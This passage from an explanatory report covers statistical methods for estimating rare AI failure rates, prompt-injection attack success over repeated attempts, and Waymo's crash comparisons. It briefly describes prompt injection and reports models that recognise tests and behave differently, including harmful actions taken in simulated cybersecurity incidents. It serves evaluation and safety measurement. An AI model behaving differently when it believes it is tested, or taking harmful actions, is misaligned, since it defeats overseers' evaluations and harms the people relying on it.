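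Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the old samples. With the broadest definition, the importance sampling methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples were concentrated on stories that were toxic under the narrow definition. The splitting estimates were within 15% of the reference.

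#### Splitting inside the model

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to activations instead of partial replies. It estimates how often a random input makes a particular token (a word or part of a word) the model's top prediction for the next token. The method starts with activations from ordinary inputs, discards those furthest from producing the token, copies the rest and changes the copies slightly. It repeats this until the token becomes the top prediction, then multiplies the fractions kept in each round to get the estimate.

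The experiments used models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.00001 bp. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of input. At the lowest rate, a token occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value is uncertain.

The new method was usually less biased than its closest rival, which also works with activations but tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities. However, the new method's errors varied more from token to token, and the rival performed better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. That penalty is reasonable for a safety test, so the new method is not automatically the better choice, despite its lower bias.

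The activations the program tests also may not correspond to any real input, because it draws them from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit at the extremes of that distribution, which more computation can't correct.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) found that importance sampling over inputs worked better than extrapolating from activations. But on the same benchmark, Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because none of the sampled inputs produced them. The difference may come partly from the scoring. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which can turn a zero into a positive estimate. A developer testing a new system can't make this adjustment because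 the true probabilities are unknown.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably not contain the riskiest prompt that a million customers will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how risky that prompt will be. They measure the probability *p* that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it is tiny, and convert it to a score:

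score = −ln(−ln *p*)

One method fits a straight line relating each of the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the riskiest prompt in a larger set. The method is justified by extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. A straight line corresponds to the Gumbel pattern.

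Suppose the line passes through a probability of 1 in a million (1 in 10^6) for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 1 in 100,000 (1 in 10^5) for the riskiest of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then reduces the exponent by a sixth. The next exponent is about 4.2, so the riskiest of 10,000 prompts would have a probability of about 1 in 15,000.

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest | Source |
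|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 bp | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1 bp | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.7 bp | Extrapolation |
| 100,000 | 3.4 bp | Extrapolation |
| 1,000,000 | 13 bp | Extrapolation |

These figures describe one prompt in each set, so the 13 bp is not an average failure rate for a million requests. Jones and colleagues also use the predicted probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one failure, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all prompts. That chance can be high even when each prompt is unlikely to fail.

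#### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

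The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Developers may therefore be able to use the method to tell when failures are likely at scale, but a single forecast is a poor basis for claiming that a rate is below some limit.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful text. This takes a single pass through the model, so they could check very small probabilities without billions of samples. But a model can usually express the same information in many ways, so the probability of one wording is only a proxy for the probability of a harmful answer. They also tried sampling whole answers and searching for a keyword, which measures that probability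 more directly but takes much more computation.

An extended line also can't predict a fault that leaves no trace in the test. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the assistant fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, and if it does, the ten highest scores will contain no hint of it. In a deployment of 90,000 prompts, there is an 83% chance that somebody uses it.

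### What the savings depend on

Importance sampling over inputs requires the tester to know how common each kind of input is in real use. If the risky inputs in the invented example make up 2% of requests instead of 1%, the true rate is 10 bp, but the developer will still report 5 bp with a relative standard error of 10%. Suppose the 1% came from finding 10 risky requests in a log of 1,000. The exact 95% interval for that share is about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the overall failure rate could be from 2.4 to 9.2 bp even if the test perfectly measured the 5% failure rate on risky inputs. Classifying more logged requests would narrow this range without running the assistant again.

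Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by making every version of a template equally likely. Their 2.5 bp is accurate for that mixture, but real customers don't send every version of the dolphin problem equally often. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which is a strong assumption when another model wrote the test prompts. Real requests can also change after the test.

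The search must also cover every important kind of failure. Suppose the invented assistant has a second fault that makes it fail on 5 bp of ordinary requests, so the true rate is about 10 bp. The test includes only 2,000 ordinary requests and has a 37% chance of finding no failures among them. If it finds none, the developer would report 5 bp with a narrow interval that excludes the true rate. If one ordinary request fails, its weight of 1.98 doubles the estimate.

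Focusing tests on a known fault therefore leaves less evidence about unknown ones. With no failures in 2,000 ordinary requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 bp on their failure rate. The bound would have been 7.5 bp if the developer had used all 4,000 trials on ordinary requests and seen no failures. Reporting the two parts separately would be more informative, as about 4 to 6 bp from the known fault and up to 15 bp from anything else.

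The methods also differ in the access they require. The last column of the table gives the reference that researchers used to check each method.

| Study | What the tester needs | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answers only, and inputs that fit a template | A billion draws from stored answers |
| Angell and colleagues | Activations and token probabilities | 10,000 answers per prompt |
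| Liu and colleagues | The ability to continue partial replies, plus activations for the best results | About a million stories for one task, 10,000 answers per prompt for the other |
| Parulekar and Liu | Activations | About 4.3 billion inputs |
| Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities, or a great many answers per prompt | Up to 90,000 further prompts, mostly with calculated probabilities |

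A company that rents a model from another developer usually sees only the model's answers. It can still use the cross-entropy method if it can describe its requests as templates, which is easier for invoices or bookings than for open conversation. For open conversation, it can use importance sampling with hand-chosen categories by sorting past requests into types, testing each type separately and weighting the results by how often each type occurs.

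## From a test rate to failures in use

The hypothetical developer plans to release the assistant and expects customers to give it 10 million tasks a week. At 5 bp, it would fail on 5,000 of them. But the test's interval of 0.6 to 18 bp corresponds to roughly 600 to 18,000 failures a week, and a support team large enough for 600 complaints would not cope with 18,000.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the true rate. If the rate were exactly 5 bp and failures were independent, the weekly count would fall between about 4,860 and 5,140 in 95% of weeks.

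### The cost of each failure

The number of failures is of little use without an estimate of what each one costs. At 10 million uses a week, a system that fails at 5 bp and costs customers $2 per failure would cost them $10,000 a week, while a system that fails at 1 bp and costs them $20 per failure would cost them $20,000.

Very rare failures can matter most. Suppose that once in 10 million tasks, the assistant deletes a company's records at a cost of $1 million. The rate is only 0.001 bp, but the average weekly cost is 100 times that of the 5,000 ordinary failures at $2 each. A test of 4,000 trials would miss this fault 99.96% of the time. With no deletions in the test, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be 7,500 a week. The developer needs backups and limits on what the assistant can delete, because a test of this size can't show that such costly failures are rare enough.

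### Failures over many steps

AI agents often take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and one bad step can ruin the result. If each step fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *k* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

provided that steps fail independently and nothing corrects a failure. Suppose each of the developer's 4,000 trials was a single step. The table applies the formula to the observed rate and to both ends of its interval.

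| Failure rate per step | Chance of failure in 100 steps | Chance of failure in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 bp | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 5 bp | 4.9% | 39% |
| 18 bp | 16% | 83% |

For fewer than 1% of 1,000-step tasks to fail, the developer would need a failure rate of about 0.1 bp per step. Showing that would take about 300,000 independent steps without a failure.

If the assistant corrects 90% of its bad steps, the effective error rate falls from 5 bp to 0.5 bp, and the chance of failure over 1,000 steps falls from 39% to 4.9%.

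Clustering also lowers the share of tasks that fail. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of failing in 1% of tasks and no chance of failing in the rest. The average is still 5 bp per step, but at most 1% of tasks can fail, however long they are. However failures are clustered, the chance of at least one can't exceed *k* times *p*, which is 5% for 100 steps and 50% for 1,000. The formula can therefore greatly overstate the risk, but over 100 steps it can understate it only slightly. Testing whole tasks avoids the problem, though each trial then takes much longer.

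### Repeated attacks

Security tests provide real figures for checking the independence assumption, because testers often report attackers' success rates for one attempt and for many. These tests cover prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in content an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 charts results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan for agents that use tools. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The system card also reports much lower rates on a separate coding test. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives July 2026 results for two later models on another Gray Swan benchmark. The last column of the table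 applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Many attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Tool use, 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Coding, 2025 | Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% after 200 | 45% |
| Coding, 2025 | Opus 4.5, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% after 200 | 75% |
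| Prompt injection, 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Prompt injection, 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, and the error is largest after a hundred attempts or more. In the tool-use test, the model withstood ten attempts in 66.4% of cases and a hundred in 37%. So more than half of the cases that survived the first ten attempts also survived the next ninety. If attempts were independent, only 1.3% would have done so.

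This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If attackers had a 3% chance per attempt in a tenth of the coding scenarios and no chance in the rest, they would succeed 0.3% of the time on the first attempt and 10.0% of the time within 200, as reported. The real pattern is surely more complicated, especially since the attacker in this test was a program that learned from earlier attempts.

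The lower success rates are only partly reassuring, because an attacker who can choose where to attack will look for that weak tenth, where 200 attempts would almost always succeed. A single-attempt rate also doesn't show how often repeated attacks succeed. Bathgate reports in *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* that the success rates after one attack were 12.6% for GPT-5.1 and 12.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, but rose to 87.8% and 92% after a hundred.

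Some of these tests also cover fewer scenarios than their attempt counts suggest. The 200-attempt coding results are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40 scenarios. If so, the 10.0% is 4 in 40, with an exact 95% interval of about 3% to 24%. On a test of computer use, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, and Anthropic wrote that the model had fully saturated the benchmark. The other percentages in that test fit 14 scenarios, and no successes in 14 gives a 95% upper bound of about 19%. A later result of zero is stronger evidence. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3%.

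### Why the rate may change after release

Customers may ask for different things than the testers did, or use the assistant with different software around it. In a 2025 example involving its browser extension, Anthropic found that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's earlier safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Using the rate for the model alone would have overestimated the improved product's rate almost sixfold. A company that built its own browser tool without safeguards could underestimate its own rate by relying on the 1.4%.

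All three figures come from tests with an automated attacker, so they measure the effect of the safeguards rather than the full gap between testing and real use. Measuring that gap requires a test rate and a production rate for the same model and the same kind of failure, and developers seldom seem to publish both.

Some users also look for failures and share what they find. Suppose one customer discovers a request that always makes the assistant fail, and others send it 10,000 times in a week. Across 10 million tasks, that adds 10 bp and raises the failure rate from 5 to 15 bp, although the assistant hasn't changed. Anthropic's system card warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and that determined attackers with enough time will probably do better than its results suggest.

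Developers also replace their models, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a coding test. But when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. No attack had succeeded against Opus 4.5 in what appears to be an earlier version of the graphical interface test. Anthropic had planned to develop stronger attacks, so the new model may not be weaker than the old one, but the earlier result was still a poor guide to the risk of using the new model.

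Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. If the assistant recognised 80% of its test questions as tests and never failed on those, a true failure rate of 25 bp would appear as 5 bp in the results. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 reasoned more often than Opus 4.1 about whether it was being tested, mainly in unusual or unrealistic settings. After examining the model's internal activity, the company concluded that this was not significantly hiding bad behaviour.

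Recognising a test can also make a model behave *worse*. In the simulated versions of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Their rate of harmful actions could therefore be lower in real use, though Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions either way. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in the original incidents. None of them had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with an exercise that had no permitted solution, so running more trials of the same tests would not have filled that gap.

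### How many miles show that a car is safe

Self-driving cars are the best public example of how evidence builds up after release. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, at a time when there was little evidence from use. People on US roads died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, or about 0.0001 bp if each mile is treated as a trial. By the rule of three, showing that a car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

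Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths at the human rate. An 80% chance of showing that the cars had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so showing a 20% reduction in reported injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

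*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this and similar calculations for using the normal distribution when there are few crashes. The objection hardly affects the 11-billion-mile figure, because about 99 deaths would be expected over that distance, but it matters for larger improvements. If a car had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same formula would give 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed with no deaths at all.

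Zhao and colleagues objected that such calculations ignore what people know before the driving starts. A researcher made the same point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system safety mailing list.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but Waymo considers it too short for a statistically significant death rate, so it does not publish a separate one. Instead, it compares more common outcomes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

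| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo shows its own 95% intervals as bars on charts. The counts and intervals in the table are calculated from its published reductions, with the human rate treated as exact. This simplification makes little difference to the intervals, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities.

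The estimates have become steadier as mileage has increased. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reported 73% fewer injury crashes after 22 million miles. Waymo reported a reduction of 82% after 170 million miles, and the figure has not changed since. For serious injuries, the reported reduction rose from 92% at 170 million miles to 94% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and then to 95%. That rise could easily be chance, because there have been only about three such crashes and one more would lower the latest figure to 93%.

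Results for single cities can be even weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, and they would have about a 15% chance of having none.

#### What counts as a crash

The comparison uses two different sets of records. Waymo must report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. In 41% of its reported crashes, the collision changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mile an hour. Records for human drivers come from the police, who never hear about many minor crashes. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag, which are easier to match between the two sets.

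Even injury counts need adjusting, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment therefore changes the result by 8 percentage points, while chance accounts for about 3 in either direction. Waymo acknowledges that the adjustment's uncertainty is hard to quantify and that the share of unreported crashes may differ between cities.

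The serious-injury figure has no such adjustment, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. But Waymo counts a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity, and it marks cases as unknown if it hasn't obtained the report in time. There are so few confirmed crashes that one or two late reports could noticeably change Waymo's rate.

Crash rates also depend on the unit counted. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so the second figure is the right kind of benchmark, and using the first would make its cars look worse. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) has a mismatch that is harder to correct. It calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles,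 but its incidents include near misses and come from several places, while its miles come only from California. The paper rightly warns against a simple comparison with human crash rates.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the kinds of crashes that driverless cars have, handles unclear definitions sensibly. It uses a range for which crashes would count as reportable to the police, for both driverless cars and human drivers, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on which crashes are counted.

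#### Which roads, drivers and software

Quartz (2026) reports criticism that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but can't yet adjust for the time of day. Its comparison also leaves out freeways, and its current cities have little snow. The results are therefore good evidence about city streets like these, but much weaker evidence about freeways in winter.

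Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is reasonable for the company's aim of estimating what happens when its cars replace average driving. A sober, attentive driver who wants to know whether taking a robotaxi is safer than driving themselves would need a different benchmark, and Waymo points out that nobody has good mileage data for such drivers.

Waymo also combines miles from all its software versions, because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. A new version could therefore be considerably worse than average for some time before the overall rate showed it. Suppose a company has driven 270 million miles with 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, and an update doubles that rate. After another 10 million miles, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.70 to about 0.73.

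The outcomes a company chooses to feature can also change how safe its system looks. Waymo's first data release included a 48% reduction in police-reported crashes, much smaller than the reductions in injuries and airbag deployments. In June 2025, Waymo changed its website to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). This is reasonable, since severe crashes matter more and minor ones are harder to compare. Waymo still includes minor crashes in its downloadable data, but the main page no longer shows the smaller reduction.

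### When chance is no longer the main uncertainty

The developer's assistant could reach this stage within a week of release. If monitoring finds 5,000 failures in 10 million tasks, the exact interval is only about 4.9 to 5.1 bp, assuming independence. The other uncertainties are as large as they were in the original test.

| Source of uncertainty | Test of 4,000 trials | One week, 10 million tasks |
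|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.6 to 18 bp | 4.9 to 5.1 bp |
| An error of 1 bp in the judge's false-alarm rate | about 1 bp | about 1 bp |
| Counting completed harm only, or every failure in the earlier log | 5 or 50 bp | 5 or 50 bp |

Random variation in the first test hid an error of 1 bp in the false-alarm rate. With 10 million tasks, the same error is about seven times the margin of error from chance, and it changes the weekly failure count by 1,000. Chance remains the main problem only for the rarest failures, such as the deletion of a company's records or Waymo's serious crashes.

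Missed failures can be just as misleading. Suppose the developer relies on customers to report failures over 10 million tasks, and they report only one in ten. The developer would record 500 failures, or 0.5 bp, with a narrow interval far below the true rate of 5 bp. The developer can correct for this as for a judge's misses, using 100 failures that staff found by other means, such as checking order records. If customers had reported 10 of those, the exact interval for the reported share would be about 5% to 18%. Even with 10 million tasks, the developer would then know the true rate only to within a factor of about two either way, between about 3 and 10 bp.
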